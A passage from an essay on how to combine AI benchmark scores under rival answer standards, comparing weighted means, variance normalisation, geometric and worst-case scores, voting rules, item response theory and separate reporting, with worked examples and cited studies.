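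The philosophical case for equalising variance comes from work on moral uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know which moral theory is true could weight each theory by how likely it seems and choose the option with the highest expected value, but this requires a common scale for the theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) argues that the scale should satisfy a "principle of equal say", which gives theories that seem equally likely equal influence over decisions.

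The paper rejects the simpler method of giving every theory the same range, meaning the same distance between its best and worst options. Its example is Sophie, who has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a version of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion happy lives down to ten billion lives of agony. If both theories are given the same range, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie then shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, despite being 99% sure that she should. The absolutist theory gets this much influence because it puts almost every option at one of its two extremes, which gives it a high variance for its range. Equalising the variances reduces its influence.

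Gustafsson objects in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds at all plausible. The 2020 paper discusses another objection, that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, perhaps it should have little influence.

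This objection is stronger for accuracy scores than for moral theories. Moral theories may have no common unit, but a point under either A or B is one right answer in 100. If systems T and V differ by 4 points under B and 36 under A, the choice between them matters little to B's users and a lot to A's. It is reasonable for the scores under A to determine the ranking unless B has far more users or errors under B do far more harm. It is therefore more useful for evaluators to report effective weights than to equalise them. Readers who know that A's effective weight is 1.125 won't mistake the ranking for a compromise between A and B.

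### A published index with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis publishes a widely used ranking of language models and discloses its weights in full. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index combines nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category has 25% of the weight, and individual tests have between 5% and 15%. The index averages over tasks, not over rival standards, so its weights reflect how much each kind of work matters and do not favor one view of which answers are correct.

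The weights still imply some debatable trade-offs. The index gives 15% to AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long office projects, and 5% to GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents, so one point on AA-Briefcase is worth three on GDP.pdf. For AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the index gives 10% to accuracy and 5% to avoiding hallucinations, or made-up answers. A model can therefore make up for a two-point rise in its hallucination rate with a one-point rise in accuracy. That may be acceptable to someone for whom a wrong answer does little harm, but probably not to a pharmacist.

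The choice of scale matters as much as the weights. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is based on pairwise comparisons between models and has no natural zero or maximum. Artificial Analysis converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula (Elo − 500) ÷ 2000, limiting the result to that range. A lead of 100 Elo points then adds 5 points out of 100 on the test and, at the test's 15% weight, 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1000 instead would raise the index lead to 1.5 points without changing the stated weight. Artificial Analysis says it may change these parameters as models improve.

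One total can combine very different scores. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0 on version 5.0 of the index. By his calculation, the model scored 40.6 on knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 on coding and 13.0 on science. He warns that the average of the four can differ slightly from the official total, because Artificial Analysis freezes the Elo rating that it uses. The model would score 34.8 if knowledge work had 70% of the weight and the other categories had 10% each, but 18.2 if science had the 70%.

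Disclosing weights is easier than defending them. Paruolo and colleagues quote a 2009 report by Stiglitz and others on measuring social progress, which found that composite indicators are often published with their weights but that "their normative implications are seldom made explicit or justified". Being fully open also means explaining each exchange rate, such as why one point of accuracy on AA-Omniscience is worth two points of hallucination rate.

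### Weights as incentives

Developers train their models to do well on prominent benchmarks, so the weights also affect what future models will be good at. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) works out which weights a benchmark designer should choose given this effect. It treats the choice as a principal–agent problem, in which one party sets the rewards and another decides how to respond. The designer publishes weights for the items in a benchmark, and a lab decides how to improve its model.

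| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| y | The model's scores on the items |
| e | The lab's effort on each activity, such as pretraining or fine-tuning |
| G | How much each activity raises the expected score on each item |
| C | The cost of effort |
| Σ | The random variation in the scores and how it is correlated across items |
| r | How strongly the lab dislikes risk |
| w | How much society values each item |
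| v | The weights that the designer publishes |

(Haupt and colleagues write a for e and A for G.) The scores are y = Ge plus random noise, and the effort costs ½eᵀCe. The lab is rewarded according to the published score vᵀy, which is each item's weight times its score, added up. Because the lab dislikes risk, it chooses e to maximise

vᵀGe − ½eᵀCe − (r/2)vᵀΣv

The last term is the lab's penalty for an unpredictable score, and it doesn't depend on e. Setting the derivative of the other two terms to zero gives Gᵀv = Ce, so the lab's best effort is e = C⁻¹Gᵀv. The expected scores are then Mv, where M = GC⁻¹Gᵀ. M measures improvability. Its entries are large where effort raises scores at low cost, and an entry that links two items is large when the same activities improve both. The cost of the lab's effort is ½vᵀMv.

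The designer wants to maximise the value of the improvements to society, minus the cost of the effort and of the risk that the lab bears:

wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives Mw − Mv − rΣv = 0, and therefore

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

With a single item, M is a number x and Σ is a number s, and the formula becomes v* = xw ÷ (x + rs). Take two unrelated items that society values equally, with w = 1 for both, and let r = 1. An item that is easy to improve and has little noise (x = 4, s = 1) has a best weight of 0.8, while one that is hard to improve and noisy (x = 1, s = 4) has a best weight of 0.2. In this case, items of equal value should have very unequal weights. If the lab doesn't mind risk, r is zero and v* = w, so the designer should use society's values as the published weights.

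The formula for effort also applies to contested questions that name no standard. Suppose the lab can retrain its model to switch some answers from B's to A's, and each unit of effort raises the score under A by one point and lowers the score under B by one. The lab's reward per unit is then v(A) − v(B). With equal weights the reward is zero, so the lab will work on the shared questions instead. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 the reward is 0.4, and the lab will move its model towards A. This favours equal weights if the evaluator doesn't want to push developers towards either standard, but counts against them if most users work by A.

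### What the audit found

Haupt and colleagues then estimated each ingredient separately for the items in OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice tests that includes MMLU.

They based w on a survey in which 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to automate particular tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. The researchers grouped the tasks into 24 kinds of work activity, such as scheduling and analysing data, and had a language model pick the five most relevant to each test item. Two human annotators checked its choices on 28 items, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers estimated improvability from a family of models with 4 billion parameters, trained with different amounts of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). They estimated noise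 from much smaller models of 410 million parameters, each trained eight times from different random starting points.

Few of the items matched what workers wanted. Only 6% of their total relevance, as measured for automation, fell on activities where workers welcomed both automation and AI assistance, and 27–29% fell on activities where workers wanted little or no AI involvement. Mathematics items matched workers' preferences least. In a sample of 317 items, each of the 52 on mathematics had a general-knowledge item that dominated it on the two measures of worker preference.

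Supervised fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve 50.3% of the items, reinforcement learning 35.4% and pretraining 14.3%. The median cost was about $8,500 for items where fine-tuning was cheapest and $250,000 for those where pretraining was. Haupt and colleagues infer that equal weights would steer labs towards whatever fine-tuning can fix. HellaSwag, a test whose wrong answers were designed to fool weak models, had about three times as much noise as MMLU after adjusting for difficulty.

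These results identify items that probably deserve less weight, but they don't provide a set of weights. Haupt and colleagues did not calculate v*, which would require a value for r and a decision about how to combine the two measures of worker preference. Their models are also thousands of times cheaper to train than leading ones, and the researchers say they can't tell whether noise would be larger or smaller at the scale of the best systems.

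### The dispute over w

A critic can object that people who disagreed about the weights will now disagree about w, and that no formula can tell them what society values. Haupt and colleagues accept this. They call w "a normative object" and say that worker preferences leave out consumers, firms, students, scientists and effects on safety. Surveying physicists instead would probably have given the mathematics items more weight.

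But moving the dispute to the weights is useful, because parts of it then become questions of fact. An evaluator can find out how many users work by each standard and how many questions they ask, and can at least estimate the harm from different errors. People may still disagree about values, such as whether a small religious school should count as much as a large one. An evaluator who uses equal weights takes one side of that disagreement without saying so.

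One way to stop an evaluator from picking weights that favour one system is to derive them from a rule that the systems under test can't affect. *CoEvoBench* (2026), a test of AI models as researchers who improve other AI agents, does this with five benchmarks. It measures the gap between a basic agent's score and a stronger agent's score on each benchmark, and makes the weight inversely proportional to that gap. Closing the whole gap on any benchmark then adds the same amount to the average. The weights range from 7.39% to 29.11% and are the same for every model tested. The choice of reference agents still affects the weights, but nobody can adjust it afterwards to favour a particular model without changing a published rule.

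Evaluators can also let readers choose the weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), which treats each set of weights as producing its own ranking, mentions interfaces where users set the weights and see the ranking recalculated. For two systems and two standards, the evaluator only needs to report the break-even point, the weight at which the systems tie. Suppose one system scores 88 under A and 70 under B, and another scores 80 and 75. The first is 8 points better under A and 5 points worse under B, so it has the higher average whenever A's weight is above 5 ÷ 13, or about 0.38. With equal weights, it leads by 79 to 77.5. A reader who gives A a weight of 0.3 can see that the other system is the better choice, and one who gives A anything from 0.4 to 1 doesn't need to settle on an exact figure. With three standards the break-even point becomes a line, and with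 ten it is too complicated to print, so it is better to publish the scores themselves.

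## The case for combining the scores by another rule

A weighted average lets higher scores under one standard offset lower scores under another at a fixed rate, so a system can do badly under standard B and still come first if it does well enough under standard A. Some evaluators reject this in principle, because users who work by B gain nothing from points under A. They can still publish a single score or ranking, but they need a rule other than a weighted average.

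### Penalising imbalance

One such rule is the worst-case score, a system's lowest score under any standard. Another is the geometric mean, which multiplies the K scores together and takes the Kth root. This table shows both for six systems from the invented test.

| System | Score under A | Score under B | Equal-weight mean | Geometric mean | Worst-case score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
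| P | 94 | 54 | 74 | 71.2 | 54 |
| Q | 54 | 94 | 74 | 71.2 | 54 |
| R | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74.0 | 74 |
| T | 90 | 66 | 78 | 77.1 | 66 |
| U | 72 | 68 | 70 | 70.0 | 68 |
| V | 54 | 70 | 62 | 61.5 | 54 |

R ties with P and Q on the equal-weight mean but beats both under the other two rules.

With the geometric mean, a gain under one standard can still offset a loss under the other, at a rate that depends on the system's scores. To offset a small loss under B, P needs a gain under A that is 94 ÷ 54 = 1.74 times as large. To offset a small loss under A, it needs a gain under B that is only 0.57 times as large. By contrast, gains under A don't raise P's worst-case score as long as its score under B is lower.

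These rules correspond to positions in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov et al., 2022) distinguishes utilitarian welfare, the sum of everyone's utility, from egalitarian welfare, the utility of the worst-off person. The equal-weight mean is utilitarian if each standard represents the same number of users. The worst-case score is egalitarian, and the geometric mean lies between the two.

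The egalitarian rule makes sense for a health ministry that must choose one system for hospitals under both standards. With R, every hospital gets 74% accuracy, while with P the hospitals under B get 54%. But the ministry would also have to choose U over T, because U's worst-case score is 68% and T's is 66%. That choice gives up 18 points under A to gain 2 under B. And if hospitals can choose for themselves, the rule still selects R, which none of them would pick.

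How R gets its balanced scores also matters. When questions name no standard, a system that gets h shared items right and matches A on x of the 40 contested ones has a geometric mean of √((h + x)(h + 40 − x)), which is highest at x = 20. The system could get close to 20 by choosing at random. It would then apply the American threshold for hypertension to one patient and the European threshold to the next. Compared with following one standard throughout, this leaves the equal-weight mean unchanged but raises the geometric mean and the worst-case score. The incentive is much better if the questions name the standard, because a system can then raise its lower score by learning that standard, without losing points under the other.

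The worst-case score has one clear technical advantage, which is that adding a copy of a standard can't change it. Adding a bad standard can change everything, though. If an evaluator includes a set of answers so full of errors that every system scores lowest under it, that set alone determines the ranking. The lowest of several noisy scores is also biased downwards. If a system has a true accuracy of 74% under each of four standards, and the evaluator measures it on four separate tests of 100 questions, its worst-case score will average about 69.5. (The bias is smaller when the standards mark the same answers and mostly agree.)

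### The Human Development Index

The United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI), which ranks countries, combines life expectancy, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2010 the index switched from the arithmetic mean of the three to the geometric mean, as Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010) had proposed in *Improving the Measurement of Human Development*. According to *New HDI 2010*, an FAQ on the change, the old formula let a high achievement in one dimension compensate linearly for a low one in another. NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* defends the new formula on the principle that the less a country has of something, the more it benefits from an improvement.

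Critics mostly accepted the aim of the change but objected to its results. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) agreed that perfect substitution had been a dubious feature of the index. But changing only the mean, with the same data, substantially lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, made the more fundamental criticism that the index values a year of life far less in poor countries than in rich ones. He calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country, it was $0.51 a year, less than 0.3% of average income. In the richest countries it was about $9,000. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents per person and shortened the average life by a year would therefore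 have counted as an improvement in human development. The highest value was over 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest.

The cause is the same changing trade-off between scores that makes P's points under B worth more than its points under A. A geometric mean responds to proportional changes. When a country's income score is close to zero, half a dollar raises it by a large proportion, while an extra year of life raises the life-expectancy score by a small one. Switching to the geometric mean lowered the value placed on an extra year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries. Ravallion notes that different end points for the scales would have reduced the effect.

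Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, added that the new formula values extra schooling at many times its economic return, and he proposed an alternative index. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that the indices Ravallion preferred have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less sensibly. He traced each fault to particular assumptions and showed how to build an index without them.

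Accuracy scores are less likely to produce such extreme trade-offs, because useful systems rarely score near zero, but the choice of zero point still matters. P's geometric mean is 71.2, which puts it ahead of a system that scores 70 under both standards. If the test is multiple-choice with four options, the evaluator might subtract 25 points from every score to allow for guessing. P's scores would then be 69 and 29, with a geometric mean of 44.7, and the other system would rank higher with 45. Subtracting the same number from every score never changes the order under the arithmetic mean.

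An evaluator who uses the geometric mean is still choosing weights, because the formula sets an exchange rate between the scores for each system. The evaluator should calculate a few of these rates before publishing, a check that would have revealed the 51 cents.

### Standards as voters

Voting rules avoid exchange rates by ignoring the size of the scores. The evaluator ranks the systems on each standard, then combines the rankings, counting each one as a vote. Rofin and colleagues recommend this method for benchmarks that mix measures with no common unit, such as accuracy and energy use.

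In pairwise majority voting, one system beats another if it ranks higher under more of the standards. In a Borda count with m systems, a system gets m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place and so on down to zero for last. Both rules count every standard equally, however small the score differences under it. Systems T, U and V rank in opposite orders under standards A and B, so each gets two Borda points and they tie, although the score gaps are much wider under A. The objection to giving standards equal variance applies here too.

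With two standards, pairwise majority gives a winner only where neither standard disagrees, so it needs at least three to be of much use. Three standards can produce a cycle:

| System | Score under A | Score under B | Score under C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Y | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| Z | 70 | 75 | 80 |

X beats Y under A and C, Y beats Z under A and B, and Z beats X under B and C. No ranking agrees with all three results. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and in 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved a general theorem about voting. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply his conditions to benchmarks:

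- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is a complete ranking without cycles.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter ranks X above Y, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of X and Y in the result depends only on how each voter ranks X against Y.
- Non-dictatorship: no voter's strict preferences always prevail.

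With at least three candidates and two voters, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions. Pairwise majority violates social ordering, as the cycle shows, and the Borda count violates independence.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, illustrate the second failure with three models and nine tasks. Four tasks rank the models 1, 2, 3; three rank them 2, 3, 1; and two rank them 3, 1, 2. If each model gets a point whenever it beats another on a task, models 1 and 2 tie with 10 points and model 3 has 7. A fourth model then joins. It loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but to model 1 on only six, so model 2 now leads by 19 points to 16, although no task has changed its order of the first three. (The paper mistakenly gives model 1 a total of 17.)

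This theorem is a weaker argument against the mean than it may seem. Arrow's conditions concern rules that use only rankings, and the mean of X's accuracies doesn't depend on which other systems the evaluator tests. If the evaluator has accuracies on the same questions under every standard, the scores share a common unit, one right answer. Converting them to ranks discards how many questions each system answered correctly and makes the result depend on which other systems were tested.

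### How voting changes published rankings

Rofin and colleagues applied several voting rules to the leaderboards of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older tests of language understanding that include a score for humans. On GLUE, the human score rose by up to 13 places, to second. On SuperGLUE, a machine came first by the mean, but humans came first under plurality and the Copeland rule. Plurality counts only first places, while the Copeland rule subtracts a system's losses in pairwise contests from its wins. Humans did best on several tasks, so they gain from rules that reward winning tasks and ignore the size of losses elsewhere.

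Choosing between voting rules is a value judgement too. Plurality favours a system that ranks first under some standards, even if it does very badly under the rest. The threshold rule favours the system that ranks last under the fewest standards, which makes it more similar to the worst-case score.

The rules also differ in how much they depend on which other systems are included. Rofin and colleagues started a leaderboard with two random systems and added the others one at a time. On GLUE, adding systems changed the ranking an average of about 8 times per run under the Borda count, about 3 times under Copeland, and never under the arithmetic mean.

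Gordienko and colleagues looked for both failures in HELM MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and 23 models, most of them from around the time of GPT-4. They treated each metric, such as accuracy, running time or output length, as a voter. They found cycles in 51 of the subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. When they ranked the 15 most accurate models by average rank, a version of the Borda count, adding one more model could change the order of the existing models in 44 subjects. In world history, adding the less accurate Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's.

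The figure of 51 makes cycles look more common than they are. Gordienko and colleagues counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle under any three of six metrics. In a separate analysis of 198,702 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. With three metrics, the rate depended mainly on how much they had in common:

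| Voters | Consistent majority rankings |
| --- | --- |
| Three accuracy metrics | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy metrics, one efficiency metric | 99.94% |
| One accuracy metric, two efficiency metrics | 80.84% |

### Disagreement and instability

Irrelevant changes can also affect rankings based on means. Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that rank models by how often they beat each other. In the benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models on that task but shouldn't change their order. In the others, they added weaker models. In both cases they searched for the changes that would alter the ranking most.

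Benchmarks were less stable when the rankings from their tasks disagreed more. The correlation between disagreement and instability, measured as the proportion of pairs of models that changed order, was 0.96 for the averaging benchmarks and 0.61 for the others. On the Open LLM leaderboard, where the disagreement was strong, one model could move by 86% of the length of the ranking. This test is extreme because it allows almost all of a task's answers to be random. With at least half of the answers in each task intact, the largest move was still 45%.

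Random errors in a reference standard also narrow the gaps between systems without changing their expected order. So on yes/no questions, a standard with a 25% error rate has half its normal influence on the mean but keeps its full influence in a vote. This favors voting if the evaluator thinks the standards deserve equal influence despite their errors. The mean suits an evaluator who would rather give careless standards less influence.

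### When majority voting would work for standards

All these studies treat tasks or metrics as voters. Arrow's theorem also applies to reference standards, because it makes no assumption about what the voters are. The frequencies found in these studies don't apply, because rival standards grade the same answers. The more items the standards agree on, the more similar their rankings tend to be. Standards that agree on most items should behave like the three accuracy metrics, which never produced a cycle, while standards that disagree on many may behave more like accuracy and speed.

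Gordienko and colleagues examine conditions under which pairwise majority satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain. The first two require an odd number of voters, at least three:

- Single-peaked rankings: the systems can stand in a line so that each voter has a favourite point on it and likes systems less the further they are from that point in either direction.
- Group-separable rankings: any set of three or more systems splits into two groups, with every voter ranking one group entirely above or entirely below the other.
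- Near-consensus: any two voters disagree about at most one pair of systems.

The first condition would hold for standards that differ only in a threshold. For example, guidelines might diagnose hypertension at 130, 135 and 140, and systems might each apply their own threshold but be otherwise equally good. A system's accuracy under a guideline falls as its threshold moves away from the guideline's, because it misclassifies the readings between the two. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, and the system that the 135 guideline ranks first wins. Some people will regard letting the middle standard decide as a fair compromise. Schools of religious law probably don't fall in a single order from lenient to strict, because a school that is stricter on one question can be more lenient on another.

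An evaluator can test these conditions on the score table. If none holds, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether the majority ranking is still consistent, and then whether one system beats all the others. If neither is true, the evaluator can report the smallest group of systems that each beat every system outside the group. When classifiers were ranked by accuracy and two measures of computing time on 80 OpenML datasets, only four datasets met any of the conditions. But 40 had a consistent majority ranking, another 21 had a system that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a smallest group that left out at least one system.

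Evaluators who combine scores by voting must still decide how much each standard counts. Gordienko and colleagues show that an evaluator can give a metric more weight by counting its ranking several times. Including a copied standard can do the same by accident. If the voters are A, B and an exact copy of A, the result always matches A's ranking.

### A single scale of ability

A third approach treats the scores as evidence of an ability that nobody can observe directly. Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational and psychological testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and the properties of each question, such as its difficulty. This is useful when systems answer different questions, because a strong system given hard questions can average lower than a weak one given easy questions. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) makes this case against simple averages with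 simulated data. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted IRT models to eight safety benchmarks, partly because overlap between benchmarks makes their combined scores hard to trust.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a related measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the equation behind it:

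score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, which sets how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

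Nobody has to choose the weights in this method, but using it still involves a value judgement that whatever makes scores rise and fall together is what's worth measuring. That assumption is fairly reasonable for general capability. The equation explained 81% of the variation in scores, on average, for benchmarks with more than 40 results. It fits specialised models less well. Several Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do.

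They also acknowledge that the choice of benchmarks affects the result. The method uses each benchmark's average score and not the answers to individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though no question or answer had changed. An evaluator who listed two near-identical standards would have the same problem.

### Why contested items don't fit the scale

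Suppose an evaluator applies the same equation to reference standards instead of benchmarks. If every slope is positive, a more able system scores higher under every standard, so all the standards must rank the systems in the same order. But the standards don't rank P and Q in the same order. The equation fits P, Q and R best when it matches their scores under one standard and has a slope of almost zero for the other. If the other is B, the equation predicts about 74 for all three systems under B, which is wrong by 20 points for both P and Q.

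Across T, U and V, the scores under A fall from 90 to 54 while those under B rise from 66 to 70. The equation can fit this pattern well if B has a negative slope. Higher "ability" then means better answers under A but worse answers under B. T has the most "ability" and V the least, yet a hospital that works by B should choose V because it scores highest under that standard.

If every answer to a contested question matches either A or B, an answer that is right under one is wrong under the other. So if the probability of matching A is σ(α(C − D)), the probability of matching B is 1 − σ(α(C − D)) = σ(−α(C − D)). Scoring the question against B instead of A reverses the sign of its slope but keeps the size the same, and the equation doesn't determine which version measures ability.

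In practice the result would depend on the shared items. If systems that do well on them also tend to follow A, perhaps only because of their training data, the fit will treat following A as a sign of ability. If the analyst allows only positive slopes, B's version of the question will get a slope of about zero and have almost no effect on the score. Either way, the method favors A on a question where competent people differ, and this is harder to see than a published weight of 0.7.

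This objection applies to questions that name no standard. When each question names its standard, a system can get both versions right, as system S does. Knowing more standards is then an ability in the ordinary sense, and a single scale may describe it reasonably well.

### More than one dimension

The obvious fix is to estimate several abilities instead of one. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) does this with multidimensional IRT, using the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The method used no information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure, but it found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety.

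Some benchmarks measured something other than what their label suggests. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually count as a safety test, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. Scores on WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer, had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning. WMDP scores a model higher when it doesn't give the dangerous answer, so models that reason better score lower. This is a real case of a negative slope, and as in the invented example, the slope is negative because the scoring rule rewards the opposite answer.

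BenchMIRT was right 79% of the time when predicting whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly. A method that assumes the model does equally well on every question in a benchmark was right 70% of the time. However, Ai2 found that the plain average was slightly better at ranking models by their performance on unseen questions. BenchMIRT's dimensions also depend on the benchmarks used. Ai2 would probably not have found a safety dimension without the ten safety benchmarks, and an evaluator would not find a dimension for a religious school that the test barely covers.

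A score table with few AI models, such as the published table for four schools of Islamic law, which has six, is a poor basis for these estimates. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated AI benchmark results under 18,000 conditions and compared four ways of fitting IRT models. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few AI models or when abilities didn't follow a normal distribution.

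With enough systems, a two-dimensional model of the invented test should roughly recover two numbers that the evaluator could have counted directly: how many shared items each system gets right, and how often it follows A on the contested ones. These two numbers are more informative than a single ability score, but to combine them into one ranking, the evaluator must again decide how much following A is worth.

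## The case for reporting the score under every standard

An evaluator who doesn't want to decide how much following A is worth can publish the score under each standard and let readers combine the scores themselves if they want to. The main argument for doing this is that an average discards information readers need. For two standards with equal weights, we can work out exactly what is lost in a few lines of algebra.

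### What the mean loses

Let d be the share of contested items in a test, r a system's accuracy on the shared items, and p the share of contested items on which it follows A. Assume for now that every answer to a contested item matches either A or B. The shared items add (1 − d)r to the score under each standard. The contested items add dp under A and d(1 − p) under B, so

a(s,A) = (1 − d)r + dp

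a(s,B) = (1 − d)r + d(1 − p)

With a weight of w on A and 1 − w on B, the weighted mean is

M(s) = (1 − d)r + d[wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)] = (1 − d)r + d[(1 − w) + (2w − 1)p]

If w is ½, then 2w − 1 is zero, so p drops out and M(s) = (1 − d)r + d/2. Two systems that do equally well on the shared items therefore have the same equal-weight mean, whichever standard they follow on the contested ones. This is why P, Q and R tie in the invented test. With d = 0.4 and r = 0.9, each has a mean of 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74, although their values of p are 1, 0 and 0.5.

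The separate scores do reveal p. Subtracting one from the other gives d(2p − 1), so a reader who knows d can calculate

p = ½ + [a(s,A) − a(s,B)] ÷ 2d

For P, this is 0.5 + 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 1. The reader can also calculate r from the sum of the two scores, and so knows everything the formulas describe about the system. The reader can calculate only r from the equal-weight mean.

With unequal weights, the mean does depend on p, but readers can't separate its effect from that of r. If A has a weight of 0.7, R's mean is 74. A system that gets only 46 of the 60 shared items right but follows A on every contested one scores 86 under A and 46 under B, so its mean is also 74. A system that gets all 60 shared items right but follows A on only five contested ones scores 65 under A and 95 under B, which again gives a mean of 74. A hospital that works by B would find the last system about twice as accurate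 as the one before it.

A system's score under A differs from its equal-weight mean by d(p − ½), which is at most half the contested share. On the invented test, a system with a mean of 74 could score anywhere from 54 to 94 under A. If only 5% of the items were contested, the mean would be within 2.5 points of the score under either standard.

Averages of other measures can hide differences in the same way. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses programs that look for melanoma, a skin cancer, in pictures of moles. Precision is the share of flagged moles that are melanomas, and recall is the share of melanomas that the program flags. Evaluators often combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean. A program with 90% precision and 50% recall has the same F1 score, 64.3%, as one with 50% precision and 90% recall. The first program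 misses half of all melanomas. The second misses only a tenth of them, but half of the moles it flags are not melanomas.

### Third answers and third standards

A system can also give an answer to a contested item that matches neither standard. If q is the share of contested items on which it follows B, the equal-weight mean becomes (1 − d)r + d(p + q)/2. The mean still stays the same when the system switches from A's answer to B's, but it falls when the system switches to a third answer. A low mean can therefore result from mistakes on shared items or from answers to contested items that neither standard accepts.

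In this case, even the separate scores can't distinguish R from a system with a different pattern of answers. R gets 54 of the 60 shared items right and matches each standard on 20 of the 40 contested ones. Another system could get all 60 shared items right, match each standard on 14 contested ones and give a third answer to the remaining 12. Both would score 74 under each standard. An evaluator can distinguish them by adding a column for accuracy on the shared items, which is 90% for R and 100% for the other system.

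With three standards and yes/no questions, the equal-weight mean gives two-thirds of a point for the majority's answer to a contested item and one-third for the minority's. Suppose a test has 30 contested items, and standards A, B and C each disagree with the other two on ten of them. A system that always follows A matches A on all 30 items and B and C on 10 each, for an average of 16.7. Systems that always follow B or C have the same average. A system that always gives the majority's answer matches each standard on 20 items, so its average is 20. The mean therefore depends on how often a system agrees with the majority, but readers can't tell from it whether the system follows A, B or C.

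When the questions name the standard, the mean measures how well a system applies both standards, but a system that applies A well and B badly can have the same mean as one that does the reverse. For example, with the matching guideline in the prompt, the seven Gemini models had an equal-weight mean of 79.7% across the US and International versions of the contested cases. A British hospital couldn't tell from that figure alone that the models did worse on the International versions.

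### What readers can calculate for themselves

A reader who has the separate scores can calculate the mean for any set of weights, the geometric mean, the worst-case score and the ranking under each standard. With K standards, the mean gives only one equation for K unknown scores, so a reader can't recover the separate scores from it.

Publishing several means with different weights would solve this, but only by letting readers work out the individual scores, so an evaluator might as well report those scores directly. For example, P's mean is 74 with equal weights and 82 with a weight of 0.7 on A. Raising A's weight by 0.2 added 8 points, so P's two scores must be 40 points apart, with 94 on A and 54 on the other standard.

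A user who works by standard A needs only the score under A. Engineers who serve users of every standard may find the mean good enough, and they can calculate it from the table.

Separate scores are also useful to people who reject the assumption that one kind of error can be weighed against another. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe how an evaluator can penalize a missed melanoma more heavily than a false alarm by multiplying its penalty by some factor. Any such factor assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system, which they note is ethically controversial. Someone who thinks the two can't be weighed against each other can't use a combined score, but can still use separate figures for missed melanomas and false alarms. The same is true of a believer who thinks no number of correct rulings for another school makes up for a wrong one in their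 own.

### Forms of report

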